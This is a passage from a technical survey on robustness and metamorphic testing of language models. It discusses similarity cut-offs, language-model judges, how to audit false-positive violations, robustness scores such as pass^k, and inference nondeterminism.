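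Moving the cut-off would not have fixed that system, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, in the same range as the harmful ones. Frias then tried nine encoder configurations with five cut-offs already in use elsewhere. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two kinds of pair) was 0.525 and the best was 0.70, while guessing gives 0.5. The test sets were small and came from one project, but the effect also appears in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), where a long sentence about research grants scored 0.96 against a copy with the harmless words "very well" added, and 0.98 when one of the two was negated.

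Some encoders did much better when Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. Even then, the best cut-off for pairs with similar wording was wrong for pairs with different wording. A tester who uses embeddings should choose the cut-off on human-labelled output pairs and check it on pairs written by someone else. One of Frias's repairs scored 0.75 on one set of texts and 0.53 on another set written in a separate session. Cho and colleagues' default cut-offs, 0.8 for outputs that should match and 0.4 for outputs that should differ, are stricter than those in *METAL*, but a stricter cut-off also fails more correct short answers.

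### Rank distance for lists

If the output is an ordered list, such as the five best hotels for a query, the tester can compare positions. Kendall's distance is the share of item pairs that the two lists put in opposite orders:

$$D = \frac{\text{pairs in opposite order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Between the lists A, B, C, D, E and A, C, B, D, E, only one of the ten pairs, B and C, has changed order, so the distance is 1/10. Swapping A and B instead also gives 1/10, although a user who books the first hotel on the list would care much more about that swap. The tester can give more weight to the top places, but must then choose the weights.

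The formula also assumes that both lists hold the same items. A model that writes its own list may drop a hotel, invent one, or call the Hotel Bristol "the Bristol" the second time. The program must then match names before comparing positions, which raises the same difficulty as "the NFL" did. A sensible report gives the share of items that appear in both lists and the rank distance for those items alone.

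### A language model as judge

Another option is to ask a language model whether the two outputs mean the same. The answer depends heavily on how the request is worded, as Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*. They took passages from Wikipedia, altered one sentence in each, and asked seven models to score the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 100. For a single sentence and its negation, the average score ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

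The gap became more serious in longer texts. When passages of 15 to 19 sentences contained one negated sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99 percent of the pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for 16 percent. A test with a cut-off of 90 would therefore pass nearly all of these pairs if GPT-5.6 Sol were the judge and fail most of them if GPT-4o were. Neither judge is plainly wrong, because a passage with one altered sentence in 19 is very similar to the original. But a tester usually wants to know whether anything important has changed, which an overall similarity score doesn't measure.

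Changing the instructions also changed the scores. The first prompt described what each band of scores meant. Without those descriptions, Gemma's average for passages with a negated sentence rose from 81 to 91, and with a different scoring guide it fell to 64. Aksoy and colleagues also tried a more formal method, in which Gemma listed the facts in each passage and a program calculated how many matched. Identical passages then averaged only 58, because the model worded the facts differently each time. Every tester should first check how the judge scores two identical texts, since this takes little effort.

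Judges have done better on narrow yes-or-no questions. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a judge that saw the question, a reference answer and the model's answer was right in 92.7 percent of 300 human-labelled cases. For *SLR-Eval* (2026), two people made 852 decisions about whether responses met stated criteria. They agreed with each other 89.6 percent of the time, and a single model judgement agreed with one of them 89.9 percent of the time on average.

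Raw agreement can flatter a judge, since two graders who call most answers correct will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The two people in *SLR-Eval* had a kappa of 0.75, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 58 percent of the decisions. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared model judges with human graders, whose average kappa was 0.80. The models that passed its test of human-like grading scored between 0.78 and 0.82.

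A judge can agree with people on most answers and still make errors that mostly go one way. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, agreed with people on 88.3 percent of answers. It wrongly rejected 10.8 percent of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9 percent. People considered 72 percent of the answers correct, so the judge rejected 15 percent of the correct ones, some of them because they were less specific, though accurate.

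Such a judge would greatly exaggerate a low failure rate in a perturbation test. Suppose the model really gives a different answer in 5 percent of pairs, and the judge has the same error rates when comparing two outputs. The judge would flag about 97 percent of the real differences and 15 percent of the matching pairs, so the reported violation rate would be about 19 percent. Other judges understate failures. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) traced most disagreements between its judge and people to superficial keyword matching or excessive leniency.

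Most of these studies gave the judge a reference answer or a written criterion, which a perturbation test usually lacks. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) is closer to such a test. Its judge grouped five answers to the same question by meaning and scored their consistency. The judge's score matched the human score exactly for 66 percent of 100 such lists and came within one point for 91 percent. The 66 percent figure doesn't prove that judges do worse without a reference, because a graded score is harder to match than a yes or no, but it is a reason not to assume that the 90 percent figures apply to perturbation tests.

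A judge can make the same mistake every time, so even consistent judgements need to be checked against people's. People can be unreliable too, so their agreement with one another needs to be measured first. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and their ratings correlated at 0.97 on average. When raters are that consistent, a large gap between their ratings and the judge's is probably due to error in the judge's ratings.

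### A final answer that a program can check

The tester can avoid much of this by changing the task. If the prompt asks for reasoning followed by a number on the last line, a program can ignore the reasoning and compare the two numbers. *Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026) notes that an embedding model might give a similarity of about 0.85 to sentences that differ in their numbers, whereas comparing the final answers reveals the difference.

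The program still has to find the answer and recognise that "0.5", "1/2" and "half" are equal. It also ignores everything before the last line, so a model can reach the same number by sound reasoning once and by a lucky mistake the next time, and pass both times. Zheng and colleagues describe work on mathematics and physics problems in which a model's overall accuracy poorly predicted how stable its reasoning steps were.

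Some generated outputs, such as database queries, can be run. Two queries may look different but be equivalent, so a tester can run both and compare what they return, as one method in the survey by Zheng and colleagues does. A summary has no final answer to extract, but the tester can write questions that any good summary should answer, such as who won and by how much, and compare the answers. This takes more work, and it misses any error those questions don't cover.

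### What METAL's violation rates can support

*METAL* tested three models from 2023: Google's PaLM text-bison, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, quantized (stored with less precise numbers) to save memory. It applied 273 relations across six tasks, with about 42,000 requests to each model. Violation rates were lower on classification than on generation. Llama 2 reached 0.99 on summaries, and all three models had rates of about 0.9 on a fairness test for question answering. The models are now outdated, but any similar result can be read the same way.

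The gap between classification and generation could arise from the output rules alone. A model that ignored the text and labeled each comment "not toxic" with probability 0.9 would give both comments in a pair the same label with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 0.82, so its violation rate would be only 18 percent. A model that ignored the text when writing summaries would fail nearly every pair. Exact match on a few labels is easier to pass by chance than a test of the distance between texts, so the lower violation rates for classification don't show that the models were more robust at it.

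The cut-off is a less convincing explanation for Llama 2's 0.99 on summaries. Two competent summaries of one article share its subject and most of its names, so their embedding scores tend to be high. If these scores behaved at all like those in the audit by Frias, ordinary rewording would seldom take them below 0.6. The outputs probably went wrong in some more drastic way, such as breaking off, wandering from the article or ignoring the instruction. That may be a real weakness in a small quantized model, but the tester would need to know whether it also happened with unchanged input. If two runs on the same unchanged article fell below the cut-off 95 percent of the time, the perturbations could account for only 4 of the 99 percentage points.

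Wording is a more likely cause of failures in the fairness test, because short answers can be correct and still score below 0.6. If the test compared pairs, wording alone could produce a failure rate of 0.9 only if 90 percent of acceptable answer pairs fell below the cut-off, which seems too many. If it compared sets of five versions, a failure chance of about 21 percent per pair would be enough, assuming the pairs were independent. Three very different models also scored about the same, which suggests that the test's design had a large influence.

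The content of the answers also changed. A blog post, *Exploring the METAL framework to test LLMs*, reports that in some fairness tests the model responded only to the character assigned in the prompt and left the neutral question unanswered. The post interprets these results as signs of bias towards particular groups. Failing to answer the question is a fault, but it shows bias only if it happens more often, or does more harm, for some groups than for others. Requiring the outputs to be similar doesn't distinguish biased failures from unbiased ones.

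In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample several outputs for the original prompt and several for the changed one. They compare the similarities among the original prompt's outputs with the similarities between the two groups, so ordinary variation in wording sets the baseline and no fixed cut-off is needed. In one experiment, they put a role such as "doctor" or "comedian" before a healthcare question. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight comparisons with medical roles showed a statistically significant shift, while five of the eight with other roles did. Even with no detectable shift, the measured distances for the medical roles were between 0.17 and 0.25 rather than zero.

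A significant shift is not necessarily an error, since someone who asks the model to answer as a comedian presumably wants a different answer. The method also relies on embeddings, so it could miss a change from "withhold" to "administer" if the rest of the answer stays the same.

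## Checking how many reported failures are real

A violation rate counts both the model's errors and the test's mistakes. To tell them apart, someone has to read a sample of the violations. *METAL* did not do this, but Cho and colleagues did, as part of a much larger study.

### The LLMorph study

Cho and colleagues built 36 of the 191 relations in their online *Metamorphic Relations Catalog For Testing NLP Systems* into a tool called LLMorph. They used it to test GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Hermes 2, an open model fine-tuned from Mixtral 8x7B. All three models are now old, but the ways the test itself went wrong are still relevant.

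The study covered four tasks, with 1,000 examples of each: answering questions about a passage, natural language inference, scoring sentiment, and relation extraction, in which the model says how two people or things in a text are related. Short programs made the simple changes, such as typing errors, and Hermes 2 made the complex ones, such as paraphrases. Where an input had two parts, such as a premise and a hypothesis, the researchers changed one, then the other, then both. This gave 561,267 test groups, each made up of a source input and its follow-ups. (The paper's tables add up to 549,548, a difference too small to matter here.)

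Overall, 18 percent of the groups violated their relation. The rate was 12 percent for question answering, 17 for inference, 25 for sentiment and 32 for relation extraction. GPT-4 had a rate of 14 percent, Llama 18 and Hermes 21.

Relations differed far more than tasks or models did, from almost 0 to 80 percent. Two of the inference relations that almost never failed rule out just one label. For example, if A implies B and B implies C, the model must not label A and C a contradiction. The label "neutral" would also be wrong, but the relation allows it. Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off in which relations that are too weak miss failures and ones that are too strong raise false alarms.

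The test with the 80 percent rate is for relation extraction. It swaps two names that have a one-way relation and checks whether the model gives the opposite relation. If the model describes Charles I as the father of Charles II, after the swap it should describe Charles II as the son of Charles I. A model that ignores the order and answers "father" both times fails, as it should. But a model that answers "successor" after the swap may also fail, although Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

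Cho and colleagues recommend this relation because it produces many violations and few false positives. The evidence that false positives are few is thin. They read at most three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, and this relation applied to only one task, so they read at most nine of its violations. Even if only 72 percent of the relation's violations were real errors, all nine would be real about one time in twenty.

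### Comparing the relations with human labels

All four datasets come with human labels, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether each source answer was right. They had no labels for the follow-up answers. The table gives the approximate percentage of groups in each category.

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53 | 27 |
| Relation violated | 11 | 10 |

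(These are rounded averages over several breakdowns of the results, so they add up to 101 and imply a violation rate of 21 percent instead of 18.)

Consistent answers were often wrong. The source answer was wrong in 37 percent of groups, and the relation still held in most of these (27 percent of all groups). A model that misreads a question will often misread its paraphrase in the same way.

A violation is also weak evidence that the source answer is wrong. The source answer was wrong in 10 of 21 violations (48 percent) and in 27 of 80 passes (34 percent). Where the source answer was right but the relation failed, the follow-up answer or the test is probably wrong. A labelled test of the original inputs would miss those follow-up errors, so the two methods complement each other.

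The labels for relation extraction were unreliable. The dataset lists several relations for each text, and Cho and colleagues picked one at random as the expected answer. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", so a model can give a true answer that doesn't match the label. For the three metamorphic relations applied only to this task, the source answer disagreed with the label in 87 to 89 percent of groups. Models that did reasonably well on the other tasks are unlikely to have been wrong that often. Excluding relation extraction would lower the average share of wrong source answers across tasks from about 40 percent to roughly a quarter.

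Newer models also give consistent wrong answers. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on logic problems. It rewrote the problems without changing their logical meaning, for example by turning "All birds can fly" into "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The models' answers differed in 21 to 29 percent of the groups of equivalent problems. In another 14 to 22 percent, the answers matched but were wrong.

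The results for DeepSeek Reasoner show that the violation rate can be misleading on its own, since it would have favored the less accurate of two prompts. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on the source problems rose from 62 to 72 percent, and the share of groups with both answers right rose from 50 to 57 percent. But the violation rate rose from 21 to 29 percent, while the share of groups with matching wrong answers fell from 29 to 14 percent.

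### Why some violations are false

Three of the LLMorph researchers divided up 967 violations to check by hand and judged 62 percent to be real errors. (The paper's introduction gives the number of violations as 937.) The share was similar for all three models, so false positives don't explain GPT-4's lower violation rate. The share varied much more by relation and task, and Cho and colleagues report false positive rates from 0 to 70 percent. The paper doesn't report how often the judges would have agreed on the same case.

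The most common cause of false failures was a bad change to the input. Some changes went too far, such as a misspelling that made "capital" unrecognisable. Others left the correct answer the same when the relation required it to change. For instance, adding "not" to a sentence about Chile's rainfall shouldn't change the answer to a question about its capital. Synonyms can also cause false failures in sentiment scoring, since replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review can reasonably raise the score.

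In question answering, 31 percent of the false positives came from different ways of declining to answer. A model might write "unknown" for the source input and "The passage does not say" for the follow-up. These answers mean the same thing, but the similarity score did not mark such pairs as equivalent. Cho and colleagues had set the cut-off for that score to catch 75 percent of the real errors in a trial set, so it also missed some real errors.

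In relation extraction, 24 percent of the false positives came from entity pairs with several valid relations. If the model calls Charles II the "son" of Charles I the first time and his "successor" the second, both answers are right, but the test still fails.

Cho and colleagues argue that false positives are no worse when testing language models than in earlier tests of language software, and Terragni repeats the point. The comparison by Cho and colleagues only partly supports this, since 11 of the 15 earlier studies they list reported a highest false positive rate below LLMorph's 38 percent. But many of the earlier studies used relations designed for the task being tested, whereas LLMorph deliberately applied some relations to new tasks, so the language models may not be the cause of its higher rate.

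### Correcting the violation rate

Multiplying the violation rate (0.18) by the share of real errors (0.62) gives a rough corrected estimate that the tests caught a real error in about 11 percent of groups.

The estimate is rough because Cho and colleagues drew three violations at random from every combination of model, task and relation, so a combination with 10 violations counts as much as one with 5,000. Balanced sampling is a good way to find the causes of false positives, since it keeps a few relations with thousands of violations from dominating the sample.

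Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs for each of two relations. One relation produces 400 violations, of which 30 percent are real, and the other produces 20, of which 90 percent are real. A balanced sample would put the share of real errors at 60 percent. Multiplying that by the overall violation rate of 21 percent gives a corrected rate of 12.6 percent. In fact there are 120 + 18 = 138 real errors in 2,000 pairs, or 6.9 percent. To get this right, the tester has to weight each group of violations by its size:

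$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_h V_h\,p_h$$

Here *N* is the total number of tests, $V_h$ is the number of violations in combination *h*, and $p_h$ is the share of those violations that judges considered real.

It's hard to tell whether 11 percent is too high or too low for LLMorph. Relation extraction had the highest violation rate and many false positives, which suggests that 11 percent is too high. Sentiment had the next highest rate, but it had fewer false positives because its numerical scores were easy to compare.

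### Running the failures again

To find out how many violations were due to chance, Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed groups nine times with the same texts. Counting the original run, 28 percent failed all ten times and 62 percent failed at least six times. They concluded that this instability between runs was not a major concern.

That seems too generous. The other 38 percent failed in at most half of the runs, and 8 percent never failed again. More importantly, nobody reran the groups that had passed, and some of those would have failed on another run.

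The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many groups that passed the first time would fail in a new run. On average, the groups that failed the first time failed again in about 61 percent of the reruns. If the overall violation rate stays at 18 percent, these groups would contribute 0.18 × 0.61, or about 11 percentage points, to the rate in a new run. The other 7 points must come from the 82 percent of groups that passed, so about 9 percent of those would fail. A single run may therefore give a fair overall rate but be a poor guide to which inputs cause failures.

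Repeated failure doesn't prove that an error is real. Of the false positives caused by a bad change to the input, 46 percent failed all ten times, compared with 21 percent of the real errors. This is expected, because a question that has lost its meaning stays meaningless on every run. None of the false positives caused by different wordings of "unknown" failed every time, because the model sometimes used the same wording twice.

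In LLMorph's hand-checked sample, keeping only groups that fail at least six times out of ten would have raised the share of real errors only from 62 to about 63 percent. This filter would have kept 54 percent of the real errors and 51 percent of the false positives.

### Filtering with a program or a model

An automatic check on the changed text targets the most common cause of false failures. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tried this on small classifiers. Each changed text and its original had to support each other to some degree, according to an inference model. To test fluency, they also required that the changed text not be much less probable than the original according to GPT-2.

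The filter sharply reduced the number of reported failures. In one test on film reviews, a program deleted the word that most influenced DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. The label changed in 17.57 percent of cases, but the label changed and the text passed both checks in only 1.71 percent of all cases. Chen and Besenk take such drops as evidence that unfiltered tests greatly exaggerate how fragile models are.

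Their human check suggests that the filter also discarded many good tests. They paid people to judge 383 pairs of texts drawn from all their methods. The judges said the original label still fit 95 percent of the 189 changed texts that passed the inference check, but also 66 of the 108 that failed it. Valid texts may be rarer among those that changed a model's answer, so we can't infer from this how many of the rejected failures were real. Such a filter is useful for collecting trustworthy examples of failure, but the failure rate measured after filtering is probably too low.

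Using a language model to screen violations has a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues drew 360 violations at random from their logic tests and had GPT-5.4 look for rewrites that had changed the meaning. It flagged 54, and human checkers confirmed that the meaning had changed in four of them. In one other case, a program had misread the tested model's answer, bringing the total to five false positives, or 1.4 percent. Starting from formal logic probably prevents many bad rewrites, but people didn't check the 306 violations that GPT-5.4 left unflagged. If one in ten of those was also false, the rate would be about 10 percent.

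### Auditing a sample of violations

A tester can check their own results in a few days with two or more judges.

1. Save both inputs, both outputs, the relation and the model version for every test, including those that pass. A display that highlights the differences between the two versions, like the one Cho and colleagues built, makes the reading faster.

2. Count the violations for each relation and task, then draw some at random from each. With a simple random sample of 100 violations, the estimated share of real errors has a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to 5 points takes about 385. The same numbers apply to a claim about a single relation, so three or nine cases are enough to spot a problem but not to measure it.

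3. Show the judges the two inputs without the outputs, and ask whether the relation should hold. Then show the outputs and ask whether they differ in a way that matters, and which of them is wrong. A judge who has already seen the model's answers may be tempted to find a reading of the input that fits them.

4. Have at least two people judge each case independently, and report their agreement. Chen and Besenk's judges had a kappa of 0.50, which is only moderate. If many cases remain in dispute, calculate the result once with all of them counted as real and once with none.

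5. Sort the false positives by cause, because the repairs differ. A program can convert every form of "unknown" to a single label before comparing outputs. For relation extraction, the tester can accept a set of correct answers or make the model choose from a fixed list. If a change often destroys the meaning, it needs a gentler setting or a replacement. Test the repairs on a new sample, since they will look better than they are on the cases that prompted them.

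6. Correct the violation rate with the weighted formula, and publish the uncorrected rate beside it.

7. Read some of the pairs that passed as well. If the violation rate is 18 percent and 5 out of 100 passing pairs contain the same mistake twice, then about 4 percent of all tests contain an error that the violation rate leaves out.

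## Turning the results into a robustness score

After checking for false positives, the tester has the model's answers to the original and every changed version of each question, and needs to reduce them to one or two numbers to publish. Several scores are in common use, and they can rank the same two models differently.

### One original and one changed version

Suppose a tester gives two models 100 questions with four options each, first as written and then with typing errors. Model A falls from 90 correct to 81, because 12 answers go from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. Model B falls from 60 to 54. Six of its answers go from right to wrong, and another 10 change from one wrong option to another.

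In the table, *C* is the accuracy on the original questions, *P* is the accuracy on the changed questions, and *c* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25 percent here.

| Score | Formula | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | changed answers / pairs | How often the answer changes at all | 15% | 16% |
| Accuracy drop | $C - P$ | Extra errors per 100 questions | 9 points | 6 points |
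| Relative drop | $(C - P)/C$ | The drop as a share of the starting accuracy | 10% | 10% |
| Right answers lost | right-to-wrong changes / answers right at first | How often the change breaks a correct answer | 13% | 10% |
| Above-chance accuracy kept | $(P - c)/(C - c)$ | How much of the model's advantage over guessing survives | 86% | 83% |

The violation rate needs no labels, but it also counts harmless changes. Three of A's 15 changed answers were corrections, and 10 of B's 16 were swaps between wrong options. The accuracy drop ignores the swaps and subtracts the corrections from the newly wrong answers. B does better on this measure, partly because a model that starts with fewer right answers has fewer to lose. Dividing the drop by the starting accuracy gives both models the same score. Someone choosing between them should care more that A gets 81 of the mistyped questions right and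 B only 54.

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports a case in which two models match on one robustness score but differ on another. One kind of prompt change altered about 19.5 percent of the answers from both Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and GPT-4.1-Nano, a small commercial one. Accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen and 8 for GPT-4.1-Nano. The paper concludes that Qwen more often switched between wrong labels. That would explain the figures, but Qwen changing more wrong answers to right ones would explain them too. Publishing the counts of each kind of change (right to wrong, wrong to right, wrong to another wrong) would show which explanation is correct. With the starting accuracy, these counts also let a reader compute every score in the table.

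Starting accuracy is especially important when comparing a model with a compressed copy of itself. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, compressed a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by replacing its large weight matrices with smaller approximations. With two of the three compression methods, the compressed model lost less accuracy on adversarial text than the full model did, and they call this an improvement in robustness. A smaller drop doesn't establish that, because compression can also lower accuracy on clean text, and a model that guessed at random would have an expected drop of zero.

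The score in the last row of the table corrects for guessing, and *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) uses it to compare systems with different clean accuracy. A keeps 56 of its 65 points above chance and B keeps 29 of its 35, which breaks the tie in A's favour. The score becomes useless when a model starts near chance, because a one-point drop from 27 to 26 percent halves its above-chance accuracy.

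A perturbation can also push a model towards one option, such as "A", on every question. To separate this preference from a loss of information, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* subtracts each option's average score across all questions from its score on each question, then picks the highest-scoring option. This removes a constant preference without labels, but it requires the model's score for each option, which some APIs don't return.

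Relative drops help when benchmarks differ in difficulty. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The average relative drop was 21.8 percent on one benchmark and 26.4 percent on another with lower clean scores. Two models both scored 64.0 on the first benchmark before any perturbation, but one then dropped almost three times as much as the other. Because these two started from the same score, their absolute and relative drops give the same ranking.

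Papers also calculate relative drops in different ways. The formula printed in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) divides the original score by the perturbed one, so a fall from 80 to 40 would come out as −100 percent instead of 50 percent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the ratio $P/C$ and caps it at 1, which makes random variation look like a drop in performance. If chance alone moves the ratio to 0.95 half the time and 1.05 the other half, the capped values average 0.975 instead of 1.

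For generated text, a quality score can replace accuracy. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* uses ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's wording appears in the output in the same order. If ROUGE-L falls from 0.40 to 0.36, the relative drop is 10 percent. Two summaries can both score 0.40 against the reference and still contradict each other, so the paper also compares the clean and perturbed outputs directly, both by meaning and by the share of words edited.

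### Several versions of each question

With more than one changed version, the tester can report the average, the worst result or the spread. "Worst-case accuracy" has two meanings. If $s_{iv}$ is 1 when the model answers version *v* of question *i* correctly and 0 otherwise, then for *N* questions

$$\text{worst version} = \min_v \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_{iv}, \qquad \text{worst case per question} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_v s_{iv}$$

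Suppose each of five prompt versions makes the model fail on a different 4 of 100 questions. The model scores 96 percent on every version, so its worst-version accuracy is also 96 percent. But it gets only 80 questions right in all five versions, so its worst-case accuracy per question is 80 percent. The 96 percent figure suits a developer who will pick one prompt layout and keep it, but the 80 percent figure matters more if each user may phrase a question in any of the five ways.

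The per-question figure can only fall or stay the same as the tester adds versions, so a worst case over five versions isn't comparable with one over ten. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested CodeGen-16B, an older model for writing code, with one to ten versions. The measured drop grew with the number of versions and then began to level off. The paper recommends five, because the amount of testing rises in proportion to the number of versions.

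The spread is usually the standard deviation of the scores across versions, which *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* calculates for each question. It doesn't measure whether the answers are good. A question has a spread of 0.4 whether the model gets it right in four of five versions or in only one, and a spread of zero if the model always gets it wrong.

Variation in scores across prompts can also make a leaderboard unreliable. *Brittlebench* measured how well each kind of change preserved the ranking of models, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the ranking stays the same. With no worked examples in the prompt, the correlation was 0.91 for changes to the spacing of punctuation but 0.67 for changes involving quotation marks.

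### Repeated attempts at the same question

A model can also succeed on one run and fail on the next. Two scores with confusingly similar names deal with this. If *c* of *n* runs are correct (*c* is now a count), and someone picks *k* of the runs at random, pass@k is the probability that at least one is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all are:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

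pass@k is the better guide when something can pick out a good attempt, such as a set of software tests that each program must pass. If every answer goes straight to a user, pass^k is more relevant.

If a prompt has five correct runs out of six, pass@1 is 5/6, or 0.83. Any four of the six runs must include a correct one, so pass@4 is 1. Only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs avoid the failure, so pass^4 is 0.33. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power instead gives 0.48. For independent runs, the formula above is right on average, but the fourth-power method overstates reliability on average because random error in the estimated success rate raises the average of its fourth power.

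Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, extend pass^k to a family of related prompts by multiplying the scores of its members:

$$\text{family pass}^k = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \text{pass}^k(j)$$

Suppose a family has four prompts, with 6, 6, 6 and 5 correct runs out of six. The average success rate per run is 23/24, or 0.96. The family pass^4 is only 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33, or 0.33, because it requires success on four attempts at each prompt, 16 in all. Even a model that succeeds on each attempt independently with 98 percent probability would succeed on all 16 only 72 percent of the time. A low family score can therefore come from rare random failures, even when no prompt in the family is especially hard for the model. Comparing the score with family pass^1, which uses one attempt per prompt and is 0.83 in this example, shows how much the repeated attempts lower it.

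Code studies combine repeated attempts and worst cases in one score. The Robust Drop in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) is the relative fall from pass@k on the original task to pass@k in the worst case. A larger *k* raises both pass rates, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* found that their ratio stayed about the same. The Robust Drop can therefore stay stable while success rates vary widely.

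### Why identical requests give different outputs

Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, identical requests to a commercial API often give different outputs. *GYROval* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation as warning that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic".

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the standard account of the cause. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round the result of each addition, and the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step.

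The variation comes from batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their ranking, which changes the text that follows. Many people blamed parallel processing instead, on the theory that the order of addition depends on which processor core finishes first, but running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result each time.

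The lab sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

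The open-source engine SGLang now offers a deterministic mode built on this work (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). Fixing the batch problem makes results repeatable on one kind of GPU, but they can still differ between kinds (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026), and a provider may route successive requests to different machines. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities it returned fluctuated around an average.

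These small differences can affect benchmark scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across the 12 set-ups, the accuracy of a small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 1 point on a set of 500 problems. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation. Reasoning models are vulnerable because they write thousands of tokens, any of which can be a near-tie.

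Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, unless that is the setting of interest. Changing the temperature can also change the model's average score. Suppose a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. When it samples its answers, it gets 2/3 right on average. At temperature zero, it always picks the more likely answer and gets 3/4 right.

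Temperature zero also distorts perturbation tests. A typing error that lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the output unchanged, while one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a failure. It is sensible to test the model at the temperature people will use, with several runs per input.

### Subtracting the ordinary variation

The tester can measure ordinary variation by sending the unchanged inputs twice and counting how often the answers disagree. If reruns disagree 8 percent of the time and perturbed pairs disagree 12 percent, the perturbation accounts for only about 4 percentage points. Both measurements need to use the same questions, settings and comparison rule, and the runs should preferably be done in mixed order on the same day.

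The baseline can be large. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs were distinct when the same input was repeated at temperature zero, compared with 57% when the input was changed. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the shares were 9% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text, so counting distinct texts could no longer show whether changing the input had an effect. Free-text outputs therefore need to be compared by meaning, in the baseline as well as in the test.

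Rerunning only the original inputs can mislead. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" 60 percent of the time and "no" 40 percent, and a perturbation makes it 90 and 10. Two runs on the original disagree 48 percent of the time, but an original and a perturbed run disagree only 42 percent of the time. Subtracting would suggest that the perturbation had a negative effect. The remedy is to rerun the changed inputs too, which here disagree 18 percent of the time, and subtract the average of the two baselines. If $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the probabilities of answer *a* before and after the change,

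$$\Big(1-\sum_a p_a q_a\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1-\sum_a p_a^2\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1-\sum_a q_a^2\Big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2$$

The result is zero only if the perturbation changes none of the probabilities. In the example it is 42 − 33 = 9 points, even though the chance of "yes" moved by 30 points. An excess of 4 points could therefore come from moderate shifts in the probabilities on many questions, so it doesn't mean that the perturbation affected only 4 percent of them.

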